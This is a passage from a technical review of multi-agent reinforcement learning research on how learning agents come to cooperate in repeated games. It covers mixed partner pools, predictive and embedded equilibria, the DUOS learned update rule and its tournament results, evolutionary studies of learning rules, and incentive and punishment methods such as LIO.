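A small β keeps the agent close to its predicted behaviour. The simulated continuations assume this behaviour, so they are unreliable for a very different policy. The paper gives β as 0.01, which in the example would raise the probability of cooperating only to 50.5 per cent. Such steps seem too small to produce the large changes the researchers observed in 30 phases, so 0.01 may be the value of 1/β.

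### From adaptation to cooperation

In experiments with 10 random seeds, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool. Partway through training, two learning agents typically began a game by trying to extort each other and cooperated more as it went on. When an agent recognised a random strategy that did not reciprocate, it mostly defected.

To test whether extortion led to cooperation, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages, again with 10 seeds for PPI. They first trained an agent only against random strategies, then tested it against several specific ones. The agent identified its opponent's strategy and settled on the best response before the game ended.

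They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to extort it. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 points per round, which was more than its opponent earned but slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from full mutual cooperation.

Finally, the researchers trained two of these extortioners against each other. Unlike extortioners with fixed policies, these agents could adapt, and each made the other more cooperative during a game. Their weight updates then reinforced the change, so cooperation also increased from one game to the next.

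The same stages were less reliable with A2C, which the researchers ran with 5 seeds. The agent trained on random strategies again learned to adapt. The agent trained to exploit it earned about 1.25 points per round, more than its PPI counterpart, but behaved irregularly. Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complex strategy aimed at the weaknesses of that frozen agent. Pairs of such agents trained together moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

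Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the last stage includes no random strategies, so agents have less reason to keep adapting to their co-players. If an agent stops adapting, its co-player can no longer shape its behavior. A2C agents did reach stable cooperation in the full mixed pool, where half their games still required them to adapt. If this explanation is right, varied partners are needed to maintain cooperation as well as to start it.

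### Two changes that bring back defection

To test what happens when agents know whom they are facing, the researchers also trained agents that received a description of their co-player at the start of each game. For a random strategy, the description listed the strategy's action probabilities in all five situations. For another learning agent, it was a row of zeros. These agents ended in mutual defection.

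An agent with such a description can work out the best reply to a random strategy before the first move, so it doesn't need to learn from the co-player's behaviour. The zeros also let it develop a separate policy for games with other learning agents. In those games, the two agents are in the same position as two naive learners, and they learn to defect for the same reasons. Without the description, an agent can't rule out at the start that its co-player is a fixed strategy that rewards cooperation, and other learning agents can exploit this uncertainty.

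Information that helps an agent in each separate game can therefore leave a group of agents worse off. This could matter outside the laboratory, where agents often have names, owners or reputations. If agents learn a separate policy for each kind of partner, they may lose the need to adapt that makes cooperation possible in the laboratory.

In the other test, the researchers removed the random strategies and trained learning agents only with each other. These agents also ended up in mutual defection, as naive learners usually do. Neither agent met a partner that would have rewarded it for paying attention to the history.

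For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial 200,000 games in this test with sequences of random moves, in which neither player responds to the other. So the result doesn't show whether PPI agents need varied partners in the initial data, in later training or in both. The two tests also don't show how much variety is enough, since every mixed pool had the same even split and drew its fixed strategies in the same way.

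### Equilibria of agents that predict themselves

A PPI agent plays according to its model, and the games it plays become the data for its next model. Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium as a point where this loop can settle. At that point, each agent's model fits the games as well as its network allows, and the agents produce those same games when they all act on their models.

They proved that two weaker versions of this equilibrium always exist under standard mathematical conditions. In a local predictive equilibrium, no small change to an agent's weights would improve its predictions. In a mixed equilibrium, agents choose at random among several models. They could guarantee an equilibrium in which each agent has a single, globally best model only when blending any two models gives a third that the network can represent. These results do not show that training will reach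 an equilibrium, or that the agents will cooperate if it does.

A predictive equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players' policies stay fixed when one player considers changing its own. A PPI agent evaluates its actions with a model that predicts its own moves together with its co-player's, so it may treat its own choice as evidence of what the co-player will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such "embedded" agents, which model themselves as part of the world they predict.

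Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent, who play only once. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. But suppose each copy believes that the other will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating then promises 1 point and defecting 0, so both cooperate, and nothing that happens contradicts their belief. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two requirements:

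- Each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs.
- Those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens, though they may be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium (without "subjective"), in which all agents share one account of how their policies are related, so they can't each have their own beliefs about untried actions. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under an account that treats the policies as independent. Cooperation between identical copies is also one, under an account in which they always act alike.

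People have long disputed whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. It therefore recommends cooperating, because that means the copy cooperates too. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. One player's move doesn't cause the other's, so the theory recommends defecting, which earns an extra point whatever the copy does.

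Agents do not need to know in advance that they are copies. In another of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to it being an unrelated player with a randomly chosen policy. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worthwhile once an agent's probability that the other is a copy exceeds one half.

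Both agents defect at first. A copy always matches these defections, while an unrelated player matches all of them with probability m, which falls as the run gets longer. If α is the prior probability that the other player is a copy, the odds that it is one are α to (1 − α)m after the run. When α is 0.1, a copy becomes more likely than not once m drops below 1/9, and both agents cooperate from then on. But if the agents consider unconditional defectors common enough, m never falls that far and they defect forever.

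Weis and colleagues proved that a predictive equilibrium with perfect predictions is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The result is weakened by the fact that the proof allows an agent to believe that any action it never takes would lead to the lowest possible reward. Meulemans and colleagues had already shown that when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, as PPI agents do, such beliefs can make any combination of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium, including permanent defection as well as cooperation.

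The experiments also suggest that extortion followed by reciprocity, rather than reasoning about copies, made the agents cooperate. A2C agents cooperated in the mixed pool without predicting their own actions. PPI agents do predict their own actions, but they still defected when they trained only with each other, although they were presumably no less alike than in the mixed pool.

### Would it work for larger models?

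Weis and colleagues argue that their results offer a scalable way to make foundation models cooperate. Foundation models, such as language models, are large models trained on broad data. They already learn in context, and their training covers many kinds of behaviour.

The A2C results are the best support for this claim. They show that cooperation in the mixed pool doesn't depend on PPI. A2C is also far simpler than the methods of the previous sections, since it doesn't differentiate through a co-player's learning or follow a co-player through a long series of weight updates. In an interview with VentureBeat, Meulemans said that developers could get the same effect with GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models. They could create a varied pool by giving the partners different instructions or fine-tuning them differently.

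Using this method to train language-model agents remains a proposal. VentureBeat's article describes it as training a language-model agent, but the experiments used recurrent networks with 128 units. They covered one two-player game with two possible moves, in which five numbers fully describe each fixed partner. Developers could not draw partners evenly from all possible strategies in the same way for a task such as negotiation, so they would have to decide which kinds of partner to include.

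A model that can learn in context also won't necessarily use that ability to find the best response. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game where all players risk losing their savings if the group's contributions fall short of a target. With some of the scripted partners, any contribution was a loss, but no model responded by contributing nothing. Further training might teach models to adapt in this way, but we can't assume that they already do.

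More capable agents might cooperate less. All the games last exactly 100 rounds, and players who know when a game will end should in theory defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds close enough to an endless game for networks as small as theirs, but a larger model might learn to count the rounds. It might also recognise other learning agents after a few moves, which would make it more like the agents that knew their co-players' identity and ended up defecting.

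### Partners outside the pool

The experiments show that agents can adapt to strategies they have never met if these come from a familiar family. The fixed strategies in the tests were memory-one strategies, like those in training, and the learning agents in the mixed pool had trained together. Weis and colleagues did not test their agents against strategies with longer memories or against agents trained by other methods.

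Other shaping agents have done badly in such tests. In the IPD tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, M-FOS and Shaper agents trained on naive learners earned 1.42 and 1.35 points per round against each other, little more than they would have got by both defecting. The tournament did not include the agents of Weis and colleagues, whose training was more varied, so we don't know whether those agents would do better.

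Accidental moves could also disrupt cooperation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studied agents that infer each other's intentions while their actions sometimes go wrong. Against tit-for-tat, a mistake disrupted play only temporarily. When both players were making inferences, one mistake could lead an agent to retaliate. The other would then correctly conclude that it was hostile and retaliate too, so cooperation could turn into lasting conflict even though both were reasoning well. These agents used explicit probability calculations instead of trained networks, but the agents of Weis and colleagues also infer each other's behaviour, and no one has tested them with accidental moves.

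Press and Dyson's extortionate policies are memory-one strategies, so random draws from the pool will sometimes come close to them. The best reply to a fixed extortioner is to cooperate, and training in the pool rewards agents for finding best replies, so an agent that learns to do this well should give in even to an extortioner it has never met. The researchers trained an exploiter against the agent that had met only random strategies, but not against the finished agents from the mixed pool, so the exploitability of those agents is unknown.

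## DUOS: discovering a learning rule for repeated games

Shaper, COALA-PG and the agents of Weis and colleagues each use one network both to choose moves and to adapt to the co-player. DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) uses two networks. One chooses moves, and the other, which the outer loop trains, determines how the first changes after each match. Hong Jun Lee and colleagues introduced the method in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. To their knowledge, it is the first update rule discovered for an agent in games that mix common and conflicting interests.

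### Rules for a single learner

Researchers first discovered update rules for agents that learn alone. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a recurrent network that processes an agent's experience from the last step back to the first and outputs changes to its policy. The network also trains the agent to make predictions whose meaning the designers did not specify. Because the network receives the probability of each chosen action but no observations, the same rule can train agents in entirely different environments.

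In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used many more training environments and found a rule, DiscoRL, that outperforms the best hand-designed algorithms. Some of its predictions turned out to identify upcoming events, such as large rewards.

LPG's outer loop differentiates through the agent's whole course of learning. This takes so much memory that in practice researchers cover only a short stretch of updates at a time, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains. If a co-player is also learning, the calculation must pass through its updates too, and the gradients can grow out of control. DUOS avoids these problems by estimating the gradient from random variations.

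### One match, one update

In the IPD, DUOS has a memory-one policy, which a small network stores. One cycle of learning goes like this:

1. DUOS plays a match of 20 rounds with its current policy.
2. It summarises the match for each of the five situations that a memory-one policy distinguishes. Each summary contains the share of rounds spent in that situation, how often the co-player cooperated there, DUOS's own probability of cooperating there, and its average reward.
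3. The update rule, a recurrent network, reads the five summaries, the average reward for the match and DUOS's own payoff table. For each situation it outputs a number between −1 and 1.
4. DUOS adds these numbers to its log-odds of cooperating and fits the policy network to the results.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of one half has log-odds of 0. Suppose six rounds followed mutual cooperation and the co-player cooperated in four of them. DUOS estimates the co-player's probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation as (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.625. If DUOS cooperates half the time in that situation and the rule outputs 0.8, its log-odds rise from 0 to 0.8 and its probability of cooperating rises to 69 per cent. A probability of 99 per cent has log-odds of about 4.6, and every output is below 1, so moving from 50 to 99 per cent takes at least five matches.

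The rule's weights stay fixed after training, but its memory lasts from match to match, so an update can depend on how the co-player has been changing. For each new co-player, DUOS clears this memory and starts again from a random policy.

In the IPD, DUOS is similar to M-FOS, but it uses only its own experience instead of taking both players' policies as input, and it adjusts its policy in steps instead of replacing it. Lee and colleagues contrast their rule with methods that embed the learning algorithm in a black-box network. Their rule is separate from the policy, but it is itself a network with 14,881 weights, so it is hardly easier to interpret.

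### Training the rule

The outer loop looks for the rule that earns the agent the most over a lifetime of 100 matches. It maximises

E[ Σₖ wₖ Vₖ ]

where Vₖ is the average discounted reward per round with the policy that the agent has after k updates. The weights wₖ come from averaging the agent's results over its first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. Each of the first eleven policies therefore counts about sixteen times as much as each of the last fifty, which rewards rules that adapt quickly.

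In the main stage of training, 40 per cent of the weight goes to lifetimes in self-play and 40 per cent to lifetimes with naive learners. The remaining 20 per cent is split equally between a co-player that almost always cooperates and one that almost always defects.

To estimate the gradient, the researchers add random noise to the rule's outputs and measure how well the agent does afterwards. They run four lifetimes from the same starting policies, each with different noise. Suppose that after a certain update the four lifetimes earn weighted totals of 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 and 1.6. The first beats the average of the other three by 0.4. If its noise had raised the output for mutual cooperation from 0.5 to 0.7, training makes the rule output a slightly higher number in similar circumstances. Like M-FOS, this method doesn't require differentiating through the co-player's learning. The researchers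 calculate the values Vₖ from both players' policies, but DUOS needs this information only in training.

Six further rounds of training are meant to make the rule harder to exploit. In each round, the researchers freeze the rule and train a new exploiter against it. The exploiter receives DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. The researchers then continue training the rule, with exploiters as co-players in 30 per cent of lifetimes. The co-players now also include fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and one that keeps the same policy for up to ten matches before it starts to learn.

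### Credit in self-play

When two copies of DUOS play each other in training, each receives credit for the average of their two rewards. This changes the game:

| Outcome for one copy | Its own reward | Credit in training |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 5 | 2.5 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

With these credits, cooperating is better whatever the other copy does, so the dilemma disappears.

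Lee and colleagues defend this choice when they describe a version trained only in self-play. Both copies use the same rule and the game is symmetric, so their average reward equals each copy's expected reward. Write V(x, y) for the expected reward of an agent with rule x against one with rule y. DUOS's training uses the change in V when x and y change together, as they would if everyone adopted the new rule, whereas ordinary self-play uses the change in V when x changes and y stays the same.

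That is a reasonable aim for a designer whose agents will often meet copies of themselves. But it builds in much of what M-FOS agents had to find in meta-self-play, where each agent received only its own reward. Cooperation between copies of DUOS is therefore weak evidence that self-interested agents discover cooperation by themselves. The learning problem is still difficult, because the rule isn't given its opponent's type, and a copy, a naive learner and an unconditional defector each call for different treatment. Training a version with individual rewards would show how much of the cooperation depends on the shared credit.

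### Exploiting learners and cooperating with copies

When DUOS plays a naive learner in the IPD, both start by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperates in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averages 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90. The learner would have scored more by always defecting, as was also the case against M-FOS.

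To find out whether DUOS had simply reached a good extortionate policy, the researchers held its final policy fixed from the first match of a new lifetime. The learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, and DUOS's reward in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. The final policy could therefore exploit a learner that already cooperated, but it couldn't make one cooperate. DUOS's earlier policies had made the learner cooperative, which is good evidence of shaping.

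Two copies of DUOS cooperate with each other in 93.4 per cent of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Rules from separate training runs also learn to cooperate with each other, but DUOS did much less well with agents that had not gone through the same kind of training.

### The tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments of five games against other shaping methods and a naive learner. In the four matrix games, each pair met for lifetimes of 50 matches. A method's score is its average reward against the other entrants, excluding copies of itself, rescaled so that the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst 0. Four methods played all five games:

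| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| Shaper | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

DUOS won the IPD tournament with 2.18 points per round, although it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's tournaments, even though it can't outscore anyone it plays. But tit-for-tat did well by cooperating, while much of DUOS's lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without the games against that learner, DUOS would have averaged 1.93 points and LOLA, in second place, 1.83.

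DUOS's results against the other shapers are weaker evidence of cooperation. It earned 2.58 points per round with LOLA, which earned 2.76, so the two cooperated much of the time. With M-FOS, Shaper, POLA and the reconstructed COALA-PG, DUOS earned between 1.28 and 1.93, closer to the 1 point for mutual defection than to the 3 for mutual cooperation.

### Chicken and Stag Hunt without further training

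In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the IPD. The rule takes the payoff table as input, but that table never changed during training.

In this version of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 points each, and two who drive straight get nothing. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 4. DUOS cooperated well with copies of itself, averaging 2.92 points, and came third in the tournament. But M-FOS and Shaper had learned to drive straight, and DUOS didn't yield to them, so it earned only 0.11 points per round against M-FOS and 0.07 against Shaper.

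A rule trained on Chicken itself swerved for M-FOS and earned 0.98 points against it. In a tournament without Shaper, avoiding crashes this way raised DUOS's score from 1.81 to 2.11, but DUOS fell from first to third because yielding let M-FOS and POLA earn more. The rule also rewards any other opponent that refuses to give way. Its exploitability, here the extra reward that a specially trained exploiter gets compared with tit-for-tat, rose from 0.02 to 0.89.

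In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 points each, while a player who hunts a hare alone gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. DUOS outscored its co-player in all six pairings but came fifth of seven. The only way to outscore someone in this game is to hunt a hare while they hunt a stag, which gives up the best outcome for both. Training DUOS on Stag Hunt itself raised its score by 0.25 points, about the same as the gap between it and the winner.

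### Matching pennies and Coin Game

Training against exploiters helped most in matching pennies, where it reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 and improved all ten training runs. DUOS won three of its six pairings before these rounds and all six afterwards, though some by tiny margins. In the IPD, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference that could be due to chance, and the tournament score barely changed. The exploitability figures depend on how good the exploiters are, so a stronger search might find larger weaknesses.

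Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so DUOS uses a policy gradient and sorts the steps of each episode into nine groups, according to whose coin each player last picked up. The rule gives each group a multiplier between −1 and 1, which can shrink or reverse what the agent learns from those steps. After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00. A multiplier of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, so the rule produced by the outer loop was nearly the same as an ordinary policy gradient.

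DUOS still came third of five in Coin Game, ahead of a naive learner that used a different algorithm. That result counts toward DUOS's overall mean but doesn't measure shaping. There is no sign that a discovered rule can teach a co-player to cooperate in Coin Game, the only game that takes more than one choice per round. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of the rule is too restrictive.

### How fair was the comparison?

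In the matrix games, the entrants had very different information, which mostly put DUOS at a disadvantage. M-FOS and the naive learner observed their co-player's policy after every match. LOLA and POLA had to infer the policy from the co-player's actions, but they had access to the co-player's payoffs. Reciprocator, a method that adds a reward tied to the co-player's returns, observed the co-player's policy and could play 2,048 practice matches against it before each update. Shaper and the reconstructed COALA-PG used only their own experience and needed no payoff table.

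DUOS had an advantage over the M-FOS and Shaper entrants, which had trained only with naive learners, because it had also trained with copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters. This matters most for the separate self-play ranking, where DUOS came first with a mean of 0.971 over four games. A version of M-FOS trained in meta-self-play was not in the tournament, but it scored slightly higher than DUOS in both games where the researchers tested it.

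The scoring method also affects the result. Raw scores in Chicken ranged only from 1.34 to 1.56, and rescaling stretches this small range to run from 0 to 1. When the researchers added Shaper to Chicken and Stag Hunt after calculating the first scores, DUOS's overall mean fell from 0.862 to 0.815 and the naive learner's rose from 0.249 to 0.391. DUOS ranked first both times, but the sizes of the gaps between the methods' scores mean little.

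Before the tournament, the researchers tested whether their versions of the older methods worked as published. They wrote down nearly every check and its pass mark in advance. Two methods failed and did not take part:

- Advantage Alignment, which has no released code for the IPD, failed in all six runs.
- LOQA, which shapes co-players through estimates of how they value their actions, succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none with those in its released code.

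Shaper competed despite narrowly failing its IPD check. Reciprocator passed only with its released code, which differs from the formula in its paper. COALA-PG competed only in the IPD, using the reconstruction that had failed to reproduce its cooperative results. The tournament therefore shows that DUOS beats these versions, but not how it would do against the strongest form of each method.

### Which learning rules survive selection?

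DUOS's outer loop keeps the changes to a learning rule that bring more reward. Evolutionary biologists study a similar process, in which learners that earn more have more offspring or imitators.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules for improving a memory-one policy. Both try small random changes. A selfish learner accepts a change if it raises the learner's own payoff. The alternative rule accepts some changes because they raise the pair's total payoff and others because they reduce the gap between the two players' payoffs. The larger the gap, the more weight the rule gives to reducing it.

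In a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. When one of the two learners used the alternative rule instead, most pairs ended in mutual cooperation. The alternative learner occasionally cooperates even when both players are defecting, because this raises the two players' combined score. It then becomes more reciprocal, until a selfish co-player also gains by cooperating.

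Which rule spreads depends on how long players learn before selection acts. Selfish learning wins if they get fewer than about 20 learning steps. With more than about 60, the alternative rule takes over from any starting mix. Learners have to pursue fairness as well as the total payoff, because selfish learners exploited those that pursued only the total.

Dridi and Akçay (2017), in *Learning to Cooperate*, kept the learning rule simple and let the rewards evolve. Their learners repeat actions that feel rewarding, and each learner inherits how rewarding it finds each of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. The game's actual payoffs determine only how many offspring a learner has. Successful learners often found mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant, which made them behave much like tit-for-tat players. Selfish learners, which enjoyed only defecting, were still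 the most common type for about 15 to 20 per cent of the simulated time. When a pair met for only 10 rounds instead of 150, selfish learners did best, because the others had too little time to learn to defect against them.

In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) studied how strongly learners respond to differences in payoff. If switching actions would increase a learner's payoff by Δ, the learner switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β is its sensitivity. In most prisoner's dilemmas, evolution kept raising β. More sensitive learners found the advantage of defecting sooner, and average payoffs fell.

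In snowdrift games, which have the same structure as Chicken, β often settled at a moderate value. A learner with β = 2 that would lose 0.1 points by switching still switches 45 per cent of the time. If it stops yielding, a more sensitive co-player soon yields instead, and the pair moves to the outcome that the less sensitive learner prefers. The Chicken-trained version of DUOS had the same weakness as the sensitive learner, since it responded so well to its payoffs that stubborn co-players could exploit it. Couto and colleagues mainly studied learners that choose between plain cooperation and defection, so their prisoner's dilemma result doesn't cover reciprocity. When they let learners choose between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, sensitivity could evolve in any of these ways, depending on how much the players valued the future.

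People do not always learn like the naive learners in DUOS's training. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played the IPD against a generous or an extortionate computer program. Against both programs, people would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Cooperation with the generous program rose from 31 per cent in the first three rounds to 85 per cent in the last three, but cooperation with the extortionate one ended at 33 per cent. Agents that profit from exploiting naive learners may therefore gain much less from people who care about fairness.

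DUOS's training also differs from evolution in that it keeps the share of naive learners fixed within each stage, however little they earn. In an evolving population, they would die out. A naive learner earns 0.90 points per round against DUOS, while DUOS earns 2.93 against a copy of itself. No other entrant in the IPD tournament earned more than 2.76 against DUOS, so none of them could spread in a population almost entirely of DUOS agents. Such a population would cooperate nearly all the time, even though its members would exploit any naive learner that joined it. A rival trained specifically to spread in this population might still earn more than 2.93 against DUOS.

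## Learning whom to reward and punish

In the methods described so far, an agent can influence a co-player only through its moves in the game, which often affect the rest of the group too. Payments and fines let an agent target a single co-player. Researchers have built agents that learn to use them, but the designer usually supplies part of the solution, such as an action for punishing, a rule for when to retaliate or a changed reward.

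### Learning what to pay for

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which gives each agent two networks, an ordinary policy and an incentive function. The incentive function takes the agent's observation and the other agents' latest actions, and outputs a reward for each of those agents, between zero and a fixed maximum.

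A simpler approach would be to add "give a reward" to the agent's list of actions. But a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over many episodes, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. LIO instead differentiates through the recipient's learning step, as LOLA does:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
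2. Each recipient j counts the payments as part of its reward and takes a policy-gradient step, which changes its parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer i changes the weights φᵢ of its incentive function to increase Jᵢ − αLᵢ.

Here Jᵢ is the discounted reward that the payer gets from the game itself in the new episode, Lᵢ is the discounted total it paid out in the old one, and α determines how much that cost counts. The gradient of Jᵢ is

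∇φᵢ Jᵢ = Σⱼ (∇φᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ

For each recipient, LIO multiplies the effect of the incentives on what the recipient learns by the effect of that learning on the giver's own reward. LOLA predicts a co-player's learning step before it happens, while LIO measures the result afterwards.

LIO agents learn whom to reward, for what and by how much. The designer supplies the channel for giving rewards, the maximum reward and α. Recipients can't refuse a reward. The basic version also uses the recipients' parameters. Another version estimates them from the recipients' actions, but still needs the recipients' observations and the rewards they receive.

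### The price of cooperation

How large does a payment have to be in the standard IPD? Suppose that agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, both ignoring the past, and that agent 1 pays x points whenever agent 2 cooperates. The smallest payment that makes cooperation worthwhile for agent 2 depends on what agent 1 does:

| Agent 1's move | Agent 2's loss from cooperating | Agent 1's score after paying that much | Agent 2's score |
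|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Defects | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A payment of just over 2 points is therefore always enough. But an agent that cooperates and pays this much earns slightly less than it would from mutual defection, unless its co-player pays it in return. Defecting and paying just over 1 point is much more profitable. The co-player then cooperates but earns barely more than it would from mutual defection, much as with an extortioner.

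The gradient can also be worked out by hand. Agent 2 gains x − 1 − p from cooperating, so a learning step of size β changes q by β(x − 1 − p), and each extra point of payment raises q by β. Agent 1 gains 4 − p per unit of q. The gradient for x is the product of these two rates, β(4 − p), or 0.35 when β is 0.1 and p is 0.5, so agent 1 should always pay more if costs are ignored.

Costs can reverse this. If q is also 0.5, raising x by a point costs agent 1 an average of 0.5 points per round. With α = 1, this cost outweighs the 0.35, so agent 1 learns to stop paying, even if the payments would have been profitable after several more learning steps. Yang and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to α for this reason. They set α to 0.0001 in Clean Up and to 0 in the IPD, so payments in the IPD were free for the payer.

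In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) used in "Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents", defecting always gains a player 1 point, so to make cooperation worthwhile, the incentive for cooperating has to exceed any incentive for defecting by more than 1. The paper proves that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation if they have exact gradients and giving incentives doesn't reduce their own reward. In experiments with sampled games, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round. When a LIO agent met a naive learner, it offered the learner incentives to cooperate but defected itself, for a joint reward near −3.

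### Escape Room and Clean Up

Yang and colleagues designed Escape Room to require a division of labour. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 point for moving to the lever, or for moving anywhere while too few agents are pulling it. The best possible total is 9 points with two agents, if one must pull, and 8 with three agents, if two must pull.

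In 20 runs of each game, LIO agents came close to both totals. The agents that left through the door gave the others rewards for pulling the lever and received almost none themselves. Naive learners ended with negative totals because they stayed where they were or went straight to the closed door. Agents with a "give a reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. In a one-sided version, where only one agent could use the door, LOLA agents with this action succeeded in 2 of 20 runs.

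The Clean Up experiments used two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, with five runs each. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected far more apples than ordinary learners, which cleaned but then competed for the apples. Their total came close to that of agents trained centrally to maximise joint reward.

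The researchers periodically tested which actions the apple collector rewarded by pairing it with scripted partners. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward to a partner that removed pollution than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner no longer missed and so gave it no reason to distinguish the two.

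### Who pays for punishment?

Fines raise a different problem from payments. In a public goods game, five players might each have 1 unit to contribute to a common pool, which is tripled and divided equally. Each unit contributed therefore returns 0.6 units to every player, including the contributor. If one player contributes nothing until another spends 0.7 units to fine it, its contribution in the next round gives the punisher 0.6 units, slightly less than the punisher spent. The three bystanders also gain 0.6 each, but they spent nothing. The punisher may recover its cost if the free rider continues to contribute, but it would have done better still if someone else had imposed the fine. This incentive to leave punishment to others is called the second-order free-rider problem.

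*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether reputation and partner selection could solve this problem. Five agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player from another pair (third-party punishment), or both. In some populations, they also used public reputation scores to choose their partners. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's score and defecting subtracted 1. Punishing a defector added 2 and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

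Punishing cost the punisher 10 points and its target 3. The researchers compared two levels of compensation for punishing a defector:

- With 7 points back, the punisher lost 3 overall. No population learned to punish, and all ended up defecting, even those with reputations and partner selection.
- With 12 points back, the punisher gained 2 overall. Every population learned to cooperate.

A better reputation was therefore not enough to make agents punish others when doing so lowered their own reward. The designer instead rewarded agents for punishing, and also decided which punishments were just. The agents learned when to punish, when to cooperate and whom to choose as partners.

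The higher compensation let Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the two forms of punishment over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most cooperation and did so fastest. But direct punishment produced the highest total reward, especially when combined with partner selection, although about a tenth of the agents still defected. Agents using direct punishment had at first punished cooperators so often that defection persisted for about 350 episodes, which gave them plenty of practice at punishing defectors. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread before every agent had learned whom to punish, so some kept giving up 10 points to punish cooperators. Populations with both forms had twice as many opportunities for this mistake and earned the least reward. The share of cooperative moves can therefore be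 a misleading measure of how well a population is doing.

### Leaving a bad partner

An agent that can choose its partners can respond to defection by playing with someone else, rather than giving up some of its own reward to fine the defector. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) studied partner selection among 32 learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma where the other player gains five times what a cooperator gives up. When the researchers matched agents at random within densely connected networks, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. Agents cooperated more when they could learn whom to play based on each candidate's recent moves.

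The effect depended on what agents knew when they played. When they saw their partner's identity but only its last move, both players cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of games. When they saw its identity and its last five or ten moves, the share rose above 50 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the results without identities. Knowing identities allowed defectors to pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. Identifying co-players had also brought back defection among Weis and colleagues' agents, though for a different reason.

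### Fines that adapt to their effect

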